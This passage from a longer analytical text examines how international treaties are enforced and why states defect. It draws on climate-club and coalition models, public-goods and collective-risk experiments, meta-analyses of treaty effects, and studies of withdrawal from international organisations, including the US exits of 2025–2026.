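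The results depend on some generous assumptions about trade. In the model, a country benefits from imposing a small tariff, so members gain by punishing outsiders, whereas in Barrett's model they lose. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed amending trade law to forbid retaliation. Molina, Akçay and colleagues objected in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (2020) that this would require a long and difficult renegotiation. Barrett had already warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that strong trade restrictions might lack both credibility and legitimacy. If large outsiders retaliated with their own tariffs, members would gain less from punishing them and might hesitate to do it.

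### Turning enforcement into coordination

Barrett drew a broader lesson from exclusion in a 2016 presentation, *The Paris Agreement*. He argued that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, so negotiators should stop asking for voluntary sacrifices and look for treaties that each country will want to join if enough others do. His main example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and used trade measures to make countries want to join.

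Smallpox eradication shows that a problem can have this structure without any penalty. A country that eliminated the disease at home still had to guard against imported cases, so acting alone might not repay the effort. If every country eliminated it, all of them could stop using a costly and risky vaccine. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary control is worth 3 to a country and elimination at home is worth 2, but worldwide eradication adds another 4. Each country then prefers ordinary control if the others choose it, and elimination if the others eliminate the disease too. This is a stag hunt, so countries mainly need confidence that the others will also eliminate the disease.

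Barrett suggested looking for similar opportunities in parts of the climate problem, including shipping, aluminium production, electric cars and electricity transmission. A technical standard can work this way if a product becomes more useful or easier to sell as other countries adopt the standard. He accepted that countries may still coordinate on a result that falls short of the best one.

Negotiators can't always create such a situation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, concluded that linking trade to the supply of a public good produces a coordination game at best. If trade is worth too little compared with the cost of restraint, staying out remains the better choice whatever others do. The threat of a catastrophe if emissions pass a certain level can also encourage countries to coordinate, but they need to know where that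 level is. According to Barrett, uncertainty about the threshold brings back the original problem, because each country can again hope that its own emissions will make no difference.

### More hopeful models, and the promises they require

Other economists have found ways to enlarge treaties without punishing outsiders, such as requiring less of members. Finus and Maus showed that modest treaties can attract more members, and the ten-country example illustrates why. Suppose that members act on only 35% of the benefits they bring one another. In a treaty of all ten, each then cuts 3.5 units instead of 10. Each gets about 28.88, slightly more than the 28.85 it would get by leaving, so the treaty is stable. Total cuts are 35 units, compared with 100 under full cooperation and 16 under a demanding treaty of three, so in this case the modest treaty does far more good than the demanding one. Its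 stability still depends on the other nine reducing their cuts to 3.15 units each if one country leaves. If they kept cutting 3.5, a country would gain by leaving.

Harstad found that treaties are larger in a model that includes investment in green technology and lets members choose how long their agreement lasts. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can reduce emissions cheaply, so its partners will press it to accept a tighter limit in the next negotiation. Countries that foresee this invest less before the talks. Short agreements bring the next talks closer, which reduces investment and can leave everyone worse off than with no agreement.

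This weakness can encourage countries to join. In Harstad's model, members choose a long agreement if many countries have joined. If some stay out, members may prefer a short one, hoping to attract them next time. A country that stays out therefore risks replacing a good long agreement with a worse short one, which makes free riding less attractive. The argument assumes that countries can commit to emission limits for the length of the agreement, but not to levels of investment.

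Harstad noted that a country decides whether to join a treaty at the start but must decide every day whether to comply. Because a country gains from cheating until the others notice, compliance can be harder to achieve than participation. Investment in renewable energy helps, because a country with plenty of it has less to gain from breaking its emission limit. But that country also has less reason to increase its emissions in retaliation, which can weaken the threat that deters others from cheating. Harstad counted only two global climate agreements to learn from, Kyoto and Paris, which are too few to show which effect is larger.

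Matching commitments change countries' incentives by making some of each country's emission cuts conditional on the other's. Each country first announces how much it will cut for every unit that the other cuts unconditionally, and then both choose their unconditional cuts. Suppose that cutting one unit costs the country that does it 1.5 and benefits each of two countries by 1. Neither would cut alone, but if B promises to match A's cuts unit for unit, A gets a benefit of 2 for a cost of 1.5. Molina and colleagues proved, for a more general model of two countries, that such agreements reduce emissions and make both better off. They also found errors in an earlier proof for more countries, and that case remains open. Their result assumes that countries honour the matching rates they announce. In the example, once A has made its cut, B would have to pay 1.5 for a benefit of 1, so B gains by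 breaking its promise.

Payments between countries also depend on commitment. Carraro and Siniscalco found that members could enlarge a coalition by paying others to join, and that all countries might eventually cooperate, but only with some form of commitment. Nordhaus feared that bargaining over payments would break coalitions apart. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can decide, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Another pair can then overturn that deal in the same way, and this can continue indefinitely.

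Gersbach and colleagues proposed a refunding club whose members pay into a fund at the start. Each year the fund returns part of the money to members according to how much each has reduced its emissions. A member that stops cutting emissions loses refunds, and one that leaves loses its claim on the fund. With a suitable fund, members would keep to their planned cuts out of self-interest. The economists estimated that a club of all countries with modest targets would need an initial fund of less than 0.5% of world GDP. Governments would still have to make the first payment voluntarily, and the proposal relies on modest targets to induce them to do so. The fund would also have to keep paying by the agreed formula, even if powerful members later wanted their money back on other terms.

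## Laboratory experiments on defection and punishment

The membership models assume that a country free rides whenever it gains by doing so. People playing for real money in a laboratory often cooperate even when they would earn more by free riding, but their cooperation tends to decline over time. Experimenters can change one rule at a time to see what keeps people cooperating.

### How cooperation decays

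Most of these experiments use the public-goods game. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens, which are worth money at the end, and decides how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6, while the group gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens instead of 20. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

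Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999) cites a survey of 12 public goods experiments in which average contributions began at 40% to 60% of what players had. In the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing, and many of the rest gave very little.

One explanation for the decline in contributions is that players gradually learn they earn more by free riding. But when experimenters stopped a game and restarted it, contributions recovered, which learning alone can't explain. Another explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and cut back when they see free riding. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) measured how common they are by asking 140 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution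 by the other three group members, from 0 to 20 tokens. The answers could determine what the students earned, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. About 55% were conditional cooperators, and 23% would contribute nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another 12% gave more as the others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less. The remaining 10% fitted no pattern.

The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, in groups that changed every time. Contributions fell in all six sessions. Free riders added to the decline, but Fischbacher and Gächter found that it would have happened without them, because most conditional cooperators only partly match what others give. On average, students said they would contribute about 0.96 tokens plus 42.5% of the others' average contribution. If everyone followed that rule, starting from 8 tokens each, contributions would fall to 4.4 in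 the next round, then to 2.8 and 2.1. The actual decline was slower, roughly 0.6 tokens a round, because students gave more in the ordinary rounds than their stated preferences implied. In a simulation where every player fully matched what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at 8.

Members of a failing agreement may look for a culprit when there isn't one, because restraint can unravel if each member does slightly less than it believes the others are doing. The same would happen if members were willing to match one another fully but underestimated how much the others were doing.

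### Talking and punishing

Like Oye's 20 prisoners, a player in the basic game can't punish a free rider without also hurting the players who cooperated. Experimenters have therefore tried letting players talk to one another or punish individuals.

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this on groups of eight people who drew on a common resource. The more the group took, the less each further unit was worth, so everyone did best if all held back. In the version with the strongest temptation to overuse the resource, groups that could neither talk nor punish obtained 21% of the possible gain from restraint. Groups that could talk before every round obtained 73%, although their agreements were not binding.

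Punishment alone left players worse off than no punishment. When players could pay to fine one another but could not talk, they obtained 37% of the possible gain, and the fines and the fees for imposing them reduced this to 9%. Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt fines did best, obtaining 90% after subtracting the cost of punishment. Groups that choose fines may differ from other groups in ways that explain some of this success. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with Hobbes's view that agreements need force behind them, since talking worked fairly well even without fines.

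The players in those experiments had selfish reasons to punish because, as Fehr and Gächter pointed out, the groups stayed together, nobody knew which round would be the last, and players could build reputations. Fehr and Gächter removed these incentives in an experiment with 112 students, who played the four-person game described above for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The students knew when each set of ten would end. Seventy-two of them changed groups every round. The other 40 stayed with the same three partners, but even they could not track an individual from one round to the next.

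In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could assign punishment points. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher one token, and the price rose steeply to 30 tokens for ten points. Because the last round was known, the backward reasoning described earlier predicts that purely selfish players would never punish or contribute. The students behaved very differently:

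| Groups | Could players punish? | Average contribution over ten rounds | Average contribution in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Changing | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups with punishment, 82.5% of players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round, when they had no future cooperation to protect. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. Players punished in proportion to the offence. In the fixed groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received a mean of 6.8 punishment points. That would cut the free rider's 44 tokens to about 14, far less than the 32 from full cooperation.

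Fehr and Gächter attribute this punishment to anger, which makes a threat believable even when the punisher gains nothing by carrying it out. If governments react the same way, the game-theoretic models underestimate how willing they are to punish when doing so hurts them too. But the experiment made punishment unusually easy. Everyone saw exactly what the others had contributed, a few tokens could destroy a large part of the offender's earnings, and the offender could not retaliate.

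### When the offender can retaliate

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let punished players punish in return. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. Groups also earned less than in a version without punishment, because players spent money on feuds and lost the gains from cooperation. A 2004 version of the study reported that contributions declined both in fixed groups and in groups that changed every round. Keeping the same partners therefore did not prevent the decline, although it had raised contributions to nearly 20 tokens in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

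Governments that punish a treaty violation almost always face this risk, which Nordhaus left out of his climate club model.

Groups may also fail to set up any enforcement when they have the means. *Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 288 students, in groups of four, harvested tokens from a shared field on a computer screen. Uncollected tokens spread to nearby squares, so a group that waited before harvesting could collect about 548 in a four-minute round. A group that raced could strip the field in under a minute and collect about 232. Players could pay 2 cents to fine another player 4 cents.

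Each group played nine rounds, with penalties and a text chat available in some of them. In the 50 groups that began without the chat, the median harvest, net of penalties, rose from 211 tokens a round to 378 once players could talk. Of the 72 groups, 96% agreed on how to conserve the tokens, but only about a third agreed on how to enforce this. More than half explicitly decided not to use penalties, with players mostly mentioning the cost and the danger of abuse. In a survey, players reported little desire for revenge but a moderate fear of it.

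Groups with an enforcement system harvested a median of 398 tokens, compared with 358 for the rest. Groups that agreed to punish violators jointly did best, and one player noted in the chat that it was harder to retaliate against three people. The groups chose these systems themselves, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. DeCaro and colleagues also randomly chose half the groups and advised them to discuss whether and why to use penalties, to hear both sides after a penalty, and to settle disputes constructively. Of these groups, 51% built an enforcement system, compared with 14% of the others. This evidence is stronger than the harvest comparison because the advice was randomly assigned.

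Experience of failure also made groups more likely to set up an enforcement system, but only if they received that advice. Some groups began with penalties and no chat, which led to a lot of uncoordinated punishment. Of these, 58% of the groups that then received advice set up an enforcement system, compared with 8% of those that did not. Groups that could talk from the start often cooperated well enough to see no need for enforcement. A voluntary agreement that works moderately well can therefore discourage its members from preparing for a serious violation.

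In the next three rounds, of four minutes each, participants could not chat or impose penalties, yet the harvest did not fall significantly. People can evidently keep to an agreement for a while after enforcement ends, but these rounds were too few to show how long that would last.

### Punishment by ending cooperation

In a two-player game, each player can punish the other by defecting, so they don't need a system of fines. Experimenters test the theory of repeated games by having pairs play a prisoner's dilemma that continues with a fixed probability after every round. A 75% chance of another round corresponds to a discount factor of 0.75.

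Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from earlier experiments of this kind. People cooperated more when the chance of another round was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, as the theory predicts. But cooperation became common only when it also made sense for a player who had serious doubts about whether the other would cooperate.

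With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.5. But if a player thinks the partner is equally likely to defect always or to cooperate until the first defection, starting with cooperation is the better choice only if δ is at least 0.6, because the player might get 0 in the first round. Between 0.5 and 0.6, two players can cooperate if they trust each other, but will probably both defect if they are unsure. States that want an agreement to last should therefore aim for a δ comfortably above the theoretical threshold.

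### Experiments modelled on treaties

Climate change differs from the ordinary public-goods game if damage becomes catastrophic past a certain point. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) simulated this risk in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Thirty groups of six students each played a ten-round game. Every student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account per round. If the group reached €120, all six kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing it all.

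A student who paid half the money would keep €20 if the group succeeded. The table compares that with the average amount a student would keep by paying nothing in a group that failed.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Average kept by paying nothing | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Even at a 90% risk, when all six students in a group had a strong interest in success, half the groups failed, most of them narrowly. Once the others have paid nearly enough, a player gains by paying the rest, because the last payment saves far more than it costs. But students who hoped that someone else would make up the shortfall could wait too long to pay.

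*Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019) explored incentives in a computer model of a similar game, in which simulated players tend to copy those who do well. Rewards worked better than punishment at starting cooperation, especially when the risk was low, while punishment was better at maintaining cooperation once it was common. The model assumes that a budget for both already exists, so it leaves out the problem of persuading someone to pay for them.

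Experimental evidence supports Barrett's warning about uncertain thresholds. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg had groups of ten exchange non-binding pledges and then contribute towards avoiding a catastrophe. Most groups succeeded when they knew they needed 150 units. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, contributions were so low that catastrophe was almost certain. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference.

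A simple calculation explains the result. Suppose that each of ten players would lose 15 in a catastrophe and that a unit of contribution costs 1. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has contributed 149, a player who contributes the final unit avoids a loss of 15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more unit in that range reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 1.5 to the group but only 0.15 to the player who contributes it.

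The Paris Agreement relies on governments to announce their own targets and then review one another's progress. Barrett and Dannenberg tested that approach in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Review affected groups' targets and players' pledges more than it affected players' contributions, which increased only slightly, if at all. A rise in pledges after a review is therefore poor evidence that countries will do more.

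Players seem to cooperate more when they negotiate a single commitment for everyone. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compared this approach with negotiating individual commitments and with negotiating a common formula tailored to each player's situation. Players had different costs and benefits, and joining was voluntary. The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation whether or not the experimenters enforced agreements, though it benefited most from enforcement. A player who agrees to a higher common level also gets more from everyone else, while one who offers more under an individual pledge bears the cost alone. The approach is simpler to apply to a carbon price than to limits on weapons, where parties may not agree on what counts as an equal commitment.

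### How far students can stand in for states

Students playing for a few dollars in these experiments are in a different position from governments. A student decides alone within minutes and bears the result personally, while a government has to satisfy ministries, companies and voters, and may care more about security than money. We therefore can't use experiments to predict how many countries would keep a given treaty, or how large a penalty would have to be to deter defection.

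Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) added elections to the collective-risk game in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*. Some of the 630 students elected representatives to decide for them and could replace them after each game. They tended to elect selfish representatives, who contributed less than their share. The fairer players made up most of the difference to avoid losing everything, so everyone gained, but the selfish representatives and their voters gained most. Accountability to voters therefore shifted more of the cost of cooperation onto the fairer players but did not end cooperation. The 90% risk of disaster left the fairer players little choice, and they might have made up less of the difference at a lower risk.

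LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, studied 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. The leaders were more likely than students to reject low offers, even though they lost money by doing so. This makes it harder to dismiss costly punishment as a habit of inexperienced students. But the leaders were playing as individuals for modest sums, and they might not recommend costly punishment, such as a trade war, when advising a government.

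The experiments' comparisons between rules are more likely to apply to governments than the exact levels of cooperation they measured. If uncertainty about a threshold discourages contributions because no one can tell whether their own contribution will matter, governments face the same difficulty whatever the stakes. The results on punishment apply less easily, because the players were equally strong and a defector could not use its gains to take the others' money. A state may defect in order to use its gains against its rivals.

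## Statistical studies of treaty effects, compliance and withdrawal

Researchers compare states that joined a treaty with states that stayed out, or look at the same states before and after they joined. These comparisons involve real governments with a lot at stake. But researchers can't assign treaties to governments at random, as they can assign students to different rules in an experiment, so it is harder to tell whether the treaty caused the differences.

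### What 224 studies found

Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) screened 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative studies, and pooled 199 estimates from the 82 studies of higher quality. The evidence covered 53 treaties.

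*International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) set out the team's plan in advance. Two reviewers would screen each title independently, and pairs of reviewers would extract the results and judge each study's risk of bias. The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team needed a common scale. It first planned to divide the difference between members and non-members by the standard deviation of the outcome, but later converted each result into a Z-statistic instead. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. A Z of 2 or more would rarely arise by chance if the treaty had no effect.

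A Z-statistic depends on both the size of an effect and the precision of the study. Suppose a treaty cuts emissions by 2% and the standard error is one percentage point, so that Z is 2. A study with four times as much data would typically halve the standard error and double Z to 4, even though the treaty's effect was the same. The pooled results therefore show how consistently researchers detected the intended effects, but are a much weaker guide to the size of those effects.

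Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect. The 2016 plan had predicted that treaties on the economy and on national security would do best, and was right only about the economy. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, adds that some treaties may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. The summary suggests that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

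The team also compared four treaty design features. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, tended to be more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated in larger forums seemed to have weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators had to dilute the terms to get everyone to agree.

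In *Do International Treaties Work?*, the magazine Nautilus asked Mathieu Poirier, one of the team, that question, and he answered, "Not really." The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may not have studied some treaties rigorously enough to detect a benefit. An average near zero can also result from combining a treaty that works with one that backfires, and the 2016 plan named the variety of laws and outcomes as an important limitation.

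The result on enforcement fits the theory of repeated games, but governments choose which treaties include sanctions. They may accept sanctions mainly where they already expect to comply. If so, those treaties would have looked successful without sanctions. Hoffman and colleagues rated only two of the 82 studies as at serious risk of bias, but even a careful study of a treaty can't show how it would have done with a different enforcement clause.

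### Why most states comply

Most governments do what their treaties require most of the time. Simmons's *Compliance with International Agreements* (1998) recounts how the dominance of realism after 1945 pushed research on compliance to the margins. When scholars returned to the subject, they disagreed about how to interpret governments' good record of compliance.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They blamed most breaches on unclear rules and lack of capacity. A government may sincerely promise to stop illegal logging, for example, and then have too few rangers to do it. On this view, the remedy is to clarify the rules, help governments report on their conduct and pay for what they can't afford. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls this the managerial school and says its members regard formal enforcement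 provisions as almost irrelevant.

Downs and colleagues, by contrast, attributed the good compliance record to shallow treaties. They argued that governments that don't expect to be able to enforce a strict limit agree to a loose one and then keep to it. They called this a problem of endogeneity, because the same factors affect both what a treaty requires and whether governments comply.

In a two-country version of the pollution example, the need for enforcement grows quickly as the limit gets stricter. Each unit that either country cuts gives each country a benefit of 1, and cutting *a* units costs the country that makes the cut *a*²/2. Without a treaty, each country would cut 1 unit, but together they would do best if each cut 2. A country that cheats goes back to cutting 1. The last column assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and gives the longest time the other country could take to respond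 before cheating became worthwhile.

| Cut that the treaty requires | Yearly gain from the treaty, per country | Extra yearly gain from cheating | Lowest δ that deters cheating | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 21 years |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 13 years |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6 years |

Under the loosest treaty, a country would have no reason to cheat even if the victim took two decades to respond. The strictest treaty does need enforcement, so an observer who saw states comply with the loosest one and concluded that they keep their word without enforcement would be badly wrong. Still, the loosest treaty achieves more than a third of the possible gain, and the middle one achieves three-quarters.

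Breaches should be most common where governments are poor or the rules are vague if Chayes and Chayes are right, and where governments gain most by cheating if Downs and colleagues are right. Downs and colleagues concluded that self-interest and enforcement both played significant roles in the cases where states broke the rules and selection had less influence on the record.

The pooled results from Hoffman and colleagues are also moderate evidence against the managerial approach. Oversight and transparency are central to that approach, and neither was associated with better outcomes. The evidence is only moderate because governments may add oversight to treaties on problems that are already hard to solve. Monitoring can still be useful, since sanctions can't deter a breach that nobody detects, but it may improve outcomes only when the breaches it finds have consequences.

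Studies that measured treaty effects from signing found larger effects than studies that measured them from ratification or entry into force. This finding fits neither account well. Sanctions can hardly explain a change that comes before the treaty binds anyone. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments regard as normal. Governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change.

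### Changing states or choosing the willing

If willing states are more likely to sign a treaty, members will follow its rules more often than non-members even when the treaty has no effect. This is selection bias. Suppose 50 countries are willing to follow a rule and 50 are reluctant, and that 90% of the willing countries and 20% of the reluctant ones follow it with or without a treaty.

| | Countries that signed | Of these, follow the rule | Countries that did not sign | Of these, follow the rule |
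|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Reluctant | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 38 (76%) | 50 | 17 (34%) |

Simply comparing members with non-members suggests that the treaty raised compliance by 42 percentage points. Comparing willing members with willing non-members, and reluctant members with reluctant non-members, would show that it had no effect. Suppose instead that the treaty does influence reluctant members, so that five of the ten follow the rule rather than two. Compliance among members rises to 82% and the gap to 48 points, but the treaty caused only six of those points.

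Researchers can match countries by income, past conduct or type of government, but they can't directly observe willingness to comply. This problem was central to a dispute about the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's charter promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In 2000, Beth Simmons reported that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the difference largely reflected which governments had accepted the article. She used a statistical method meant to correct for unobserved differences between governments, and concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain them.

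Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection bias is a problem but disputed von Stein's conclusions. They pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain, as in the second version of the example, so evidence of screening does not rule out an effect. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the factors she could not observe were distributed. By their calculation, selection bias explained little of the difference between her estimate and the earlier one. The exchange does not settle how much treaties constrain governments in general, because it concerned a single monetary commitment and the answer depended heavily on the statistical method.

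The distinction affects how much damage a defection does. If a treaty only screens, its members would have restrained themselves anyway, so one member's departure gives the others little reason to abandon restraint. Such a treaty can survive many defections without having achieved anything. If members restrain themselves only because others do, a departure puts more restraint at risk.

### How often states leave

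Withdrawal is the easiest form of defection to count, because states usually announce it. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) use their own record of exits from 534 organisations, compiled mainly from news reports. Each organisation has a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The record contains 488 exits since 1914, about 80% of them withdrawals and the rest suspensions. The 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 average three to four a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen in recent years.

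States were more likely to leave an international organization when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when their relative power was declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain both patterns by treating withdrawal as a bargaining move. A state whose views have become unusual can't get what it wants by voting, and one that is losing power has reason to press its demands while it still has leverage. They found no consistent link between withdrawal and nationalism or populism, although the political scientist Choi has since reported that nationalism is an important driver.

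By one estimate, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave international organizations. The United States threatened in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail, and dropped the threat after winning lower costs. About half of the states that do withdraw later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, under Ronald Reagan, came back in 2003, left again in 2018 and came back in 2023. In 2025 it announced a third departure, which takes effect at the end of 2026.

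Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states were no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement mechanisms. The evidence on authority more broadly is mixed. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports that Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority, while Dijkstra and Ghassim found no relationship. Selection may also affect these results, because states that dislike strict rules may never have joined.

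Withdrawing can also make it harder for a state to reach new agreements. Bakaki and Böhmelt found that states that withdrew from economic organisations were less likely to conclude a bilateral trade agreement in the following year. Schmidt found that other states ratified fewer treaties with countries that had recently withdrawn from one. But states that left investment treaties kept most of their legal protections, according to Peinhardt and Wellhausen, because other treaties in the network provided the same ones.

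### Whether one exit leads to others

Most withdrawals are isolated. When several come close together, one country is often leaving several organisations at once. Canada, for instance, left bodies dealing with tourism, tropical timber and international exhibitions after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. Other clusters occur during political upheaval. The Axis powers and some other states left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization between 1935 and 1940, and Soviet-bloc states left several global organisations between 1949 and 1952.

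Other states are more likely to follow when an economically or politically powerful state leaves an international organisation. Britain withdrew from the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight other states had left by 2017: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas offer two explanations, both consistent with the sequence of dates. The British exit may have reduced what the remaining members gained and increased what they had to pay. Or all nine may have been unhappy with the organisation for the same reasons, in which case the later departures might have happened anyway.

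The same researchers' earlier statistical work listed contagion among the main factors behind withdrawals. That is compatible with their finding that contagion is uncommon if it greatly raises a very small risk. Suppose that each member of a 50-member organisation has a 0.1% chance of leaving in a given year, and that a powerful member's exit raises this to 1% for the other 49. The chance that at least one of them leaves within a year rises from about 5% to 39%, but the organisation would still lose only about one member every two years on average.

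States also influence one another's decisions to join treaties. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* (2019) estimated these influences from ratifications of environmental agreements. The Mershon Center, a research centre at Ohio State University, reports that the study covered 198 agreements between 1972 and 2000. According to the model, Russia would have had a 40% chance of joining the UN climate convention of 1992 if the United States had not joined. As with exits, influence is hard to separate from shared motives. A powerful state that influences whether others join a treaty may also be unable to make them leave later, because members that have already adapted to the rules may have less to gain by changing course.

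The response of the remaining members can discourage further exits. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, public support for integration rose in other member states, where voters could watch Britain's long and difficult departure. Research on the EU also suggests that further exits are more likely when the remaining members accommodate the one that leaves. A concession may keep a valuable member, as it did in the Postal Union, but the other members also learn from it that threatening to leave can win concessions.

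Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, with an extension to 2020, to find out whether withdrawals destroy them. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, went ten years without a plenary meeting or dissolved its secretariat. Overall, withdrawals did not increase the risk of death, and even the loss of several members was not strongly associated with it. Departures by founding members did increase the risk, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute to a loss of leadership and legitimacy. Organisations were more likely to survive when economically powerful states left. The case studies suggest that a powerful state's departure can prompt reforms that bring it back, or leave members who agree more with one another.

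The general result is weaker than it may sound. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expected no relationship and treated a statistically insignificant estimate as support, but such an estimate can also mean that the data contain too little information to detect an effect. The surprising result for powerful states could also arise because such states tend to belong to, and bargain with, organisations that were already sturdy.

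Survival is also weak evidence that an organisation works. The League of Nations still had 23 members, down from a peak of 58, when it dissolved in 1946, years after it had stopped restraining any major power. The data also exclude withdrawals from treaties that have no organisation of their own, such as many arms control agreements.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second administration is a hard test of these findings. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). In January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN system. The United States has also left the World Health Organization.

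Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the list of 66 unprecedented, but find it narrower than the number suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful are on the list, including those for tropical timber and for lead and zinc. Most of the other bodies outside the UN are forums, funds or programmes. Some of the UN bodies on the list have no member states, so the United States can't withdraw from them. One of these is the United Nations University, which published the 2026 analysis and so has a stake in the matter. The administration has kept its seats at the UN, where it has a veto, and at the World Bank, where it has the largest voting share.

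Based on past patterns, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect that some of the announced exits may never take effect and that a later administration may rejoin some bodies. They also suggest that the American departure from the World Health Organization may have helped the remaining members agree on a pandemic treaty. Negotiations on the treaty had begun in 2021, so the departure at most removed an obstacle. The treaty will cover less of the world without the United States, and the organisation has lost American money and expertise.

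The data on withdrawals end in 2022, so they can't show whether other states are following the United States. The earlier results also point in different directions for a US exit. A founder's exit was associated with a higher risk of collapse and a powerful state's exit with a lower one, and the United States was both a founder and the most powerful member of many organisations set up after 1945. Both patterns may be poor guides when one country leaves dozens of organisations at once, because the remaining members have to replace its contributions to all of them from the same budgets.

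## Trade: rules enforced by retaliation

The United States has not announced that it will leave the World Trade Organization (WTO), but it has kept the organisation's appeal court from working since 2019, and in 2025 it raised tariffs on most of its trading partners. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance were the only ones that consistently had their intended effects. Trade is also where governments rely most openly on reciprocity, because the injured country enforces the rules by retaliating. Reciprocity should therefore be more likely to survive a major defection in trade than in other areas.

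### Why governments want tariffs that leave everyone worse off

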